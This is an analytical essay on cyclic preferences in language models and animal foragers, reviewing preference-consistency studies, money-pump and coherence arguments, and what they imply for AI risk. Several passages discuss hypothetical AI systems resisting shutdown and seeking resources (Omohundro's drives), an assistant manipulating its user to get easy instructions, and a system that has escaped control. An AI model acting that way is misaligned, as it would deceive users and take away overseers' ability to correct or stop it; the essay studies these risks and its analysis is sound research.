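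| Pair | Rate of choosing the first | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 92% | | |
| B or C | 54% | | |
| A or C | 69% | needs 50%: passes | needs 92%: fails |

The shortfall for this triple is 0.92 − 0.69 = 0.23, although the model ranks A above B and B above C throughout. Chawla and colleagues rule out a single ranking with the same random noise for every item, but not one with more noise for some items than for others, the kind Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

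A statistically significant shortfall can still be small. With one wording and one order, the average shortfall beyond chance was typically between 0.01 and 0.09, but for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was only 0.0002 and still significant. The seven models are also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, whereas the rate below 1% applies to the largest models in the earlier study.

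Some of the failures are still real cycles. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model holds several consistent rankings and answers from different ones on different occasions, much as the adviser's ranking of meeting places changed with the day. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", formed when a model learns from text by millions of people with conflicting values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B usually placed Denver 41st by population out of the 50 cities, but two of its less common rankings placed it third, close behind New York. Triples that included Denver failed the strong test 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples.

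When the researchers hid some pairs and predicted the answers, a mixture of rankings usually did at least as well as a single ranking. But a mixture can't explain every failure of the strong test. Gemma 4 31B in the car dilemmas and OLMo 3 7B on half-lives both failed it by more than chance allows, yet the method found only one ranking for each. Unequal noise might explain these cases. So might noise that affects several items together, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they can't distinguish from multiple rankings.

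### Moral choices that depend on the order

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea of several rankings more directly, and its results mostly count against it. The researchers gave five models pairs of short scenes in which someone violates a moral principle, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being, and asked which was worse. The study covered seven principles, which make 21 pairs. The researchers took the scenes from an earlier study and used its severity ratings to group them into six sets, from severe to mild. They presented each set in two orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices across the five models.

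They did not need to repeat any question. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or symbol, so they could read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly. They then applied three tests to each set:

| Test | Sets that passed | GPT-5.2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Some ranking predicts every choice at least half the time | 36 of 60 | 10 of 12 |
| Some ranking predicts every choice at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 | 6 of 12 |
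| Some mixture of rankings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 of 60 | 5 of 12 |

The last test extends the minimum for P(A,C) that the second adviser's choices violated. With seven options, meeting that minimum is no longer sufficient, so Wasson and colleagues checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce the 21 pairwise probabilities.

If language models simply switched between consistent rankings, as Chawla and colleagues propose, every set should have passed. Several differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Wasson and colleagues used exact probabilities, so a set could fail by a margin too small to detect in ordinary data. Chawla and colleagues tested only whether a mixture of rankings predicts better than a single ranking, and a mixture can do that without fitting perfectly. The two studies also tested different models on different questions.

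Pooling is probably part of the explanation as well. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve of its sets, four of the five models passed the mixture test. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed it on average but failed it in every individual set. Averaging can turn failures into a pass, but sets that all pass cannot average to a failure, because an average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across wordings and orders. Some of the separate rankings they found may therefore be responses to different prompts, and a user who sends only one prompt may get choices that fit no mixture.

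In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the scenes in every pair changed the model's moral ranking or its violations of transitivity. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm first in one set and second to last when the researchers swapped the scenes in each pair. Averaging across sets also hid these differences. The four models that passed on average all ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people do, but for three of them, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets.

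The 24 sets that fit no ranking may seem to contradict the low rates of cycles in other studies, but the studies count different things:

| Study | What it counts | Score for random preferences | Score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Triples that form a cycle | 25% | Below 1% in the largest models |
| Buchanan and Foster | Chains that the third choice confirms | 50% | 86% to 100% |
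| Wasson and colleagues | Sets of seven options without any cycle | 0.24% | 60% |

A set of seven options contains 35 triples and fails if any of them is cyclic. If cycles were independent, a rate of about 1.5% per triple would make 40% of the sets fail. The real rate may well be higher, because one misplaced preference can create several cycles. Llama 4, the only model that failed the weak test after averaging, had cycles in 11 of its 35 triples, more than the roughly nine expected from random preferences.

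Wasson and colleagues turned off reasoning in all five models because they needed the probabilities of an immediate answer. Buchanan and Foster also tested only models that answer immediately. Neither study measured how consistently the same models would choose after reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues leave that question open.

### No measure of what an inconsistency earned

None of these measurements can show that an inconsistency was useful in training, because they record only what finished models choose. To call a cycle adaptive in any of the senses used for animals, a researcher would have to trace it to a choice rule that earned more reward than the alternatives. The studies do not record which choices earned reward, or how much a more consistent model would have earned in the same training.

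The questions are also a poor way to find the cycles that the foraging models predict. Those cycles arise when the menu is evidence about what comes next, but a choice between two films or two cities has no bearing on the next question. If a model had learned such a cycle while working on long tasks, it might appear in these tests only as an occasional error, or not at all. The low rates are good evidence that capable models do not cycle widely among outcomes described in a sentence or two. They are much weaker evidence about choices among actions in environments where a cycle could have increased reward.

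Comparing models of different sizes does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because larger models also tend to differ in their data and other training. Wang and colleagues found preferences that developers are unlikely to have intended, such as choosing shorter assignments when the work is tedious. But they had no access to versions of the models from before training on feedback, so they could not tell when in training any preference appeared.

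The closest evidence of a benefit comes from the slot machine tasks, where stating the comparisons made the models more accurate on the original pairs but less accurate elsewhere. That gain came from a change to the prompt, and the accompanying errors look like a distorted ranking.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choice probabilities that a utility function would produce at each of two levels of risk aversion, one close to zero. After training, the model's choices closely matched both targets. Further training can therefore give a language model a particular set of consistent preferences over portfolios. Both targets came from utility functions, so the experiment did not test whether the same method would teach cyclic preferences as easily.

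## Money pumps, coherence arguments and accounts of AI risk

A language model loses nothing by giving cyclic answers to hypothetical questions, but an agent that makes real trades could lose a great deal if its choices are cyclic, because it would always be willing to pay for one more swap. Proponents of one well-known argument about AI risk expect capable agents to avoid such losses and so to act on a single consistent set of goals, which may conflict with ours. The foraging models cast doubt on the inference from avoiding losses to having consistent goals, because the best policy in these models is cyclic and an honest trader still can't exploit it.

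### Three trades and a lost cent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, explains money pumps with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He imagines preferring onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He starts with a slice of mushroom pizza, and a trader makes him three offers:

1. Pineapple for mushroom, at a price of one cent. He prefers pineapple, so he pays.
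2. Onion for pineapple, free. He accepts.
3. Mushroom for onion, free. He accepts.

He now has the slice he started with and one cent less, and the trader can begin again.

The loss doesn't require a trader. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, repeats an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

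Both examples assume that the preferences stay the same and that the person will pay to act on them. The pizza example also assumes that he considers each offer on its own. If he could foresee all three, he would know that accepting the onion slice leads back to mushroom. The offer of onion for pineapple would then be a choice between mushroom and pineapple, and he prefers pineapple. He would pay his cent for the pineapple slice and turn down the onion.

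Foresight does not protect him from every series of offers, however. Imagine that he has no pizza and faces these decisions in order:

1. Buy a mushroom slice for one cent and leave, or go on.
2. Take a free onion slice and leave, or go on.
3. Take a free mushroom slice or a free pineapple slice.

He knows he would choose pineapple at the end. He prefers onion to pineapple, so he would take the onion slice before getting that far. But he prefers mushroom to onion, even at a price of one cent, so he buys the mushroom slice at the start. He pays for the mushroom slice, which he could have had free later, because he knows he would turn it down then.

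### Trading with the forager

The rate-maximizing forager does not fit the first assumption, because its preferences depend on where it is. It chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A in three worlds where its time is worth different amounts. A trader could follow it with all three foods and take a little energy for each swap. If the forager knows which world it is in, it has an ordinary ranking there, so it will give up energy to move up that ranking and then stop. If the trader moves it from world to world and lets it eat in each, it gains at least as much from each swap it accepts as it gives up.

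The trader has to deceive the forager about where it will eat in order to take its energy for nothing. A forager holding C will give up energy to swap it for B if it believes it is in the world where B and C occur. It will then do the same to swap B for A if it comes to believe it is in the world with A and B, and to swap A for C if it comes to believe it is in the world with A and C. It would give up to about 3.4 units of energy over the three swaps.

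Consistent preferences would not prevent this loss. Suppose a shopper values an umbrella at $10 in a wet week and $2 in a dry one. A trader with convincing fake forecasts can sell her an umbrella for $9, buy it back for $3, and make $6 every time. Like the forager, she needs better information, since nothing is wrong with how she ranks umbrellas and money.

### Trading with a learner that stores values for each pair

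The learner that remembers a separate value for each food in each pair is worse off. Its three foods are identical, but it came to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because it learned about one food in each pair while hungry and the other while sated. Suppose its hunger is now constant, it holds A, and the trader truthfully tells it that all three foods are the same. It remembers C as worth 2 and A as worth 1 in the pair {C,A}, so it still pays 0.1 units to swap A for C. It then pays another 0.1 units to swap C for B, and another 0.1 to swap B for A. It now holds A again and has lost 0.3 units.

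A learner with cyclic preferences can lose everything it has, but one with a single distorted value for each food has limited losses in trades like these. In the earlier example with unequal contexts, the second kind of learner valued A at 1.75, C at 1.5 and B at 1.25, although the foods were identical. A trader could charge it up to 0.25 to swap B for C and another 0.25 to swap C for A. After that, it would hold its favourite and refuse to trade.

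Observing a trained agent may not reveal which kind of cycle it has. A forager that has memorized which food to take from each pair earns as much reward in training as one that estimates what its time is worth. But if a trader offers all three pairs in one place, the forager that memorized its choices will trade round the cycle even if it has clear evidence of where it is.

### When deployment breaks a regularity

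The program that picks meeting places for the adviser could fail in the same way. In training, it answered one question a day, and each pair of places came up only on its own day of the week. Suppose the developer now lets it manage real bookings, with a $5 fee for each change. One Monday, when the adviser has a booking at the alumni center (A), the student asks whether the adviser would prefer the coffee shop (C) to the alumni center, then the business library (B) to the coffee shop, and then the alumni center to the library. The program says yes and changes the booking each time, so the adviser pays $15 and ends up with her original booking.

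The cycle was harmless, and even useful, while each pair of places was a reliable sign of the day. It became harmful, without any change in the program, because the student asked about pairs on days when those pairs had never come up before.

The developer could fix this by adding such days to the training and subtracting the fees from the reward. A policy that goes in circles would then earn less reward, and training would tend to remove it. But several policies would avoid the fees. The program could learn to check the day, if it can observe it, or to rank the places in a fixed order. It could also learn to refuse a second change on the same day, which would leave the original cycle intact whenever it answered only one question. An agent that resists a money pump may therefore still choose in a cycle when a researcher tests each pair separately.

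A program given this kind of training only on changes made within a day might still accept a series of changes spread over a week. And if different pairs still come up on different days, a program that can't see the day will probably keep its cycle for those questions, because the cycle still earns reward there.

### The case for expecting consistent utilities

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. A goal-seeking system has a reason to improve itself, and he expects this to lead it to express its goals as a utility function. He argues that it will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. Part of his case is that a system whose preferences do not fit an expected utility function has vulnerabilities that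 make it lose resources without benefit.

Expected utility is the average of an option's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky argues that if an agent doesn't visibly defeat its own purposes, we can view it as having consistent probabilities and utilities. Arguments like this, which reason from avoiding sure losses to maximizing expected utility, are called coherence arguments. Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) examines the prediction that, if the argument works, artificial general intelligences will behave as if they maximize expected utility, a prediction we could make before anyone has built one.

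The argument is appealing because it seems to need no details about how anyone will build these systems. Cycles matter to it for the same reason. If training can produce a capable agent that chooses in a cycle and loses nothing, then avoiding losses does not by itself guarantee that the agent ranks the options in front of it.

### What the theorems establish

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem supports the argument as usually stated. The best-known candidate is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's preferences among gambles fit an expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, including transitivity and completeness. Completeness means that for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem has no premise about losing money, so it cannot show that an agent which avoids losses will meet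 the conditions.

Other theorems concern losses, but they don't show that intransitive preferences lead to them. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they constrain the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding policies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

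Thornley concentrates on completeness. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. Someone with a preferential gap could lose the dollar by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, then swapping the album for the egg alone.

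The person can prevent this by never accepting anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This policy doesn't make them act against their preferences, because they have no preference between the album and the egg. Thornley proves that this holds in general for agents with preferential gaps, if their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades.

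Someone with cyclic preferences could adopt the same policy, but would then have to act against one of their preferences. After swapping mushroom pizza for pineapple, Yudkowsky's diner would have to refuse onion, since he likes onion less than the mushroom slice he gave up. Refusing ends the pump, but he prefers onion to the pineapple he is left with. Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences therefore does not extend to cyclic ones.

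In the discussion of Thornley's essay, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a short theorem that does apply to them. Let p(x,y) be the most that an agent would pay to swap x for y. Assume that no series of swaps that ends where it began has a positive total price. Then, if p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both positive, p(z,x) must be negative. Otherwise the three prices would add up to more than zero, and a trader could collect that total by leading the agent from x to y to z and back to x.

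Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles of strict preference. The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem requires transitivity, which is a stronger condition. Someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefers A to C violates transitivity without having a cycle of strict preference. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson developed money-pump arguments for all four of the von Neumann and Morgenstern conditions. Thornley reports that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and the other two conditions assume completeness, so they depend on the argument for completeness that Thornley rejects.

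Shah's theorem applies to only one of the two agents in the trading examples. The learner with values for each pair would pay up to 1 unit for every swap, so its prices add up to 3 and the theorem shows that it can be exploited. The theorem doesn't apply to the forager because it assumes that each swap has one fixed price, and the forager's price for swapping B for A depends on where it expects to eat.

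Preferential gaps may even be desirable. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) describes agents that rank short runs against each other and long runs against each other, but have no preference between a short run and a long one. They can't be maximizing a single expected utility. The agents are meant to do useful work without trying to delay their own shutdown. Their preferences are incomplete but not cyclic, so an agent can depart from expected utility without having the weakness that a money pump exploits.

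### Any behaviour maximizes something

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes a different objection, which Shah made in 2018. Whatever an agent does, we can invent a utility function that rates its actual history above every other, so the agent counts as perfectly coherent. This works for a robot that twitches at random. It also works for Yudkowsky's diner, if we say that he most wants to swap mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom, and to pay a cent along the way.

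If every possible behaviour is coherent, an agent's coherence cannot show that it will pursue a goal in any worrying sense. Transitivity likewise rules out no pattern of choices if every change of circumstances counts as a new option. So a coherence argument must also restrict what utility can depend on.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* restricts its theorem to agents that value only the state of the world at some final time, not how they reached it. If that state includes both the diner's pizza and his money, he can no longer prefer to lose a cent by going in a circle. The restriction gives the theorem some content, but it also assumes what the critics wanted proponents to show, that the agent cares about outcomes.

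Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that despite Shah's objection, coherence still creates pressure toward goal-directed behavior. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes but pursues them inefficiently, since removing conflicts among its choices would help it achieve more of them. The pressure would not apply to an agent that never cared about outcomes.

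Reinforcement learning can give an agent the missing concern with outcomes. If developers score an agent on what it has achieved by the end of a task, a policy that wastes resources by going in circles will score lower than one that doesn't. Training then favours efficient behaviour, though this depends on what the developers reward. This claim is weaker than a theorem about all possible minds, but more useful because researchers can test it. If it is right, the forager will keep its cycle, because the cycle wastes nothing in the environments where it trained.

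### What consistency costs

Consistency might not be worth the effort even for an agent that would benefit from it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite Bales for the argument that acting as an expected utility maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. In a hypothetical case where a trader who exploits cycles appears once in 10,000 decisions and takes $1 each time, removing the cycles would save an average of a hundredth of a cent per decision. An agent that had to spend more than that on checking its choices against each other would do better to accept the occasional loss.

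Intransitive choice is riskier when exploiters can find the agent, because a trader who discovers a cycle in its preferences has a reason to come back and can tell others. An agent that trades openly on the internet would therefore be under much more pressure to avoid cycles than an animal, which rarely meets anyone trying to exploit them.

Perfect consistency may also be impractical to compute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Modibo Camara, who showed that for many utility functions, no agent can compute choices that obey the axioms in a reasonable time. An agent with such a utility function can either settle for approximations or obey the axioms and risk doing badly by its original utility function. Tsetsos and colleagues proposed a similar trade-off for people.

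Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers need not aim for consistency across all situations. They favour tools with "locally coherent" preferences, meaning tools that pursue a clear objective within one task and have no aims beyond it. Many existing programs are like this. A route planner, for example, looks for the fastest route and then stops, and it cannot represent its own shutdown, let alone prevent it.

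But giving an agent different preferences in different contexts is not enough to make it a tool. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a general assistant whose reward R(s,c) depends on the state of the world s and the user's current instruction c, so its preferences change with every instruction. If it maximizes the sum of these rewards over time, it has an incentive to get instructions that are easy to satisfy, perhaps by manipulating the user. Its choices, pooled across instructions, might form a cycle even though it has one overall objective.

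### Erratic errors are a different problem

Some researchers doubt that capable AI will pursue consistent goals for a reason that has nothing to do with money pumps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way on each attempt. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided the errors into two parts:

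error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The team defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among repeated attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than usual also had less consistent errors, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

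Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, but that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. They suggest that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

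*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, objected to the use of error-incoherence as a measure. Error-incoherence is a share of the error, so it can be close to 1 even when a model rarely fails. A system very good at taking power could score as more incoherent than a person. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

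In response to this critique, members of the research team agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that they had overstated some of the implications, but they defended the main results. One of them argued that a wrong goal that varies from one attempt to the next is less dangerous than one that many copies of a model share. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their summary, which describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

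*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the questions themselves could explain the finding on length. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a longer argument could support almost any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers, whichever model was answering. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The link between length and inconsistent errors appeared in every setting the team tried, so it is probably real for models of that generation. Its cause is unclear, and the evidence on model size is too mixed to support a forecast about much more capable systems.

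None of this is evidence about cycles, because the measure cannot detect them. Suppose an agent must pick the better of two options in each of three questions, and the correct ranking is A, B, C. If it always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, it is right about two pairs and always wrong about the third. All its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A second agent knows the correct ranking but picks the better option only 80% of the time. Using squared errors, as the team did for programming tasks, its bias² is 0.04 on each question and its variance is 0.16. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8, which is higher than the first agent's even though only the first agent's choices form a stable cycle.

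### Would a cycle be reassuring?

An AI agent that chooses in a cycle can still have a stable goal, and that goal could be dangerous. The forager, for example, has a single goal, to gain energy as fast as possible, and it chooses in a cycle because it pursues that goal well.

The same could be true of an agent whose goal is money. A program might take on paid jobs, one at a time, and maximize its income per hour. If the jobs differ in length and the jobs on offer indicate how much other work is available, its pairwise choices among three kinds of job may form a cycle. It would still earn more by moving to better-paid markets and by running for longer. Whether it tried to do either would depend on how far ahead it could plan and which actions were open to it, and we could learn little about those from its choices among jobs.

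A cycle that persists when every signal is true is better evidence that the agent lacks a goal, but only for the options in the cycle. The learner with values for each pair has no consistent aim among its three foods, but it could still prefer any of them to going hungry and act effectively to avoid hunger. Similarly, people whose choices between gambles form a cycle can still plan their careers.

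Exploitable cycles give an opponent some power over an agent. In principle, a developer could use one to drain the resources of a system that had escaped control. This would be a poor safeguard, because the developer would have to know about the cycle and be able to offer the right trades, and an agent that could learn from its losses might stop accepting them.

### Does capability require consistent choices?

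The forager is also a counterexample to the opposite inference, that a highly capable agent must choose consistently between pairs of options. Any fixed ranking of its three foods would leave it with less to eat. Coherence arguments may well hold for whole policies, which an ideal forager ranks. But they don't justify predictions about an agent's choices between individual foods or actions unless choosing a given food or action has the same consequences on every menu.

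More capable language models make fewer cyclic choices, but this does not support the inference, because cyclic choices had no advantage on the questions the models answered.

Consistent choices are also easy to produce without any capability. A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet satisfies transitivity, so no money pump of this kind can exploit it, but it will still make harmful choices, such as picking arsenic over bread.

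A narrower prediction seems justified. A capable agent should have few cycles that reduce its reward in the situations where it trained, because training works against them. It may still have cycles that increase its reward there, and others that training never tested.

### Which claims about risk depend on consistency

Some accounts of AI risk would be in trouble if capable agents often chose in cycles, while others would hardly change:

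| Claim | What it rests on | What a cycle would change |
|---|---|---|
| Any sufficiently advanced AI will act as if maximizing one utility function | Coherence arguments | Counts against the claim, unless the cycle disappears when we describe options by their consequences |
| A utility function fitted to an AI's pairwise choices will predict its other choices | Consistent pairwise choice | Makes some predictions wrong |
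| An AI with a long-term goal will tend to seek resources and resist shutdown | Goal-directedness | Little, as the forager shows |
| An AI may learn to exploit flaws in how developers score it | Training incentives | Little |
| An AI may cause serious accidents through erratic errors | Unreliable behaviour | Little |

The most worrying claim for many people, that agents will seek resources and avoid shutdown, doesn't need a theorem about expected utility. Omohundro assumed from the outset that the systems seek goals. Money is useful for most goals, and an agent that has stopped running can't pursue any of them. An agent can act on these facts without being able to rank every pair of options. But the claim does need a reason to expect agents to have long-term goals. In the discussion of his essay, Thornley agreed with Shah that arguments for AI risk have to supply this reason separately, and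 that plausible ones exist. One is that developers want agents that can complete long tasks without help.

Training incentives can create risks even without such goals. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. If developers specify the objective badly, better training will reduce the first kind of bias but not the second. A more capable model would then do the wrong thing more reliably, whether or not its pairwise choices were transitive. Hägele and colleagues conclude that badly specified objectives deserve relatively more attention.

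Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore recommend studying how particular training methods shape behaviour, instead of deducing it from axioms of rationality. Some researchers have used this approach to argue that reinforcement learning could lead to deception or the pursuit of power, and others have used it to argue that deception is unlikely. They disagree about which behaviour training rewards and how networks learn, so evidence about whether agents choose consistently would not settle the dispute.

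Predicting an agent's choice between two options from its other choices does depend directly on pairwise consistency. Suppose a developer finds in testing that an agent would rather ask for permission than wait, and would rather wait than act alone. If its choices follow a ranking, it will also ask for permission rather than act alone. If they depend on what each menu of options has signalled in training, that doesn't follow, and the agent might act alone when the only alternative is to ask. The developer would have to test that pair directly, under the conditions in which the agent will face it.
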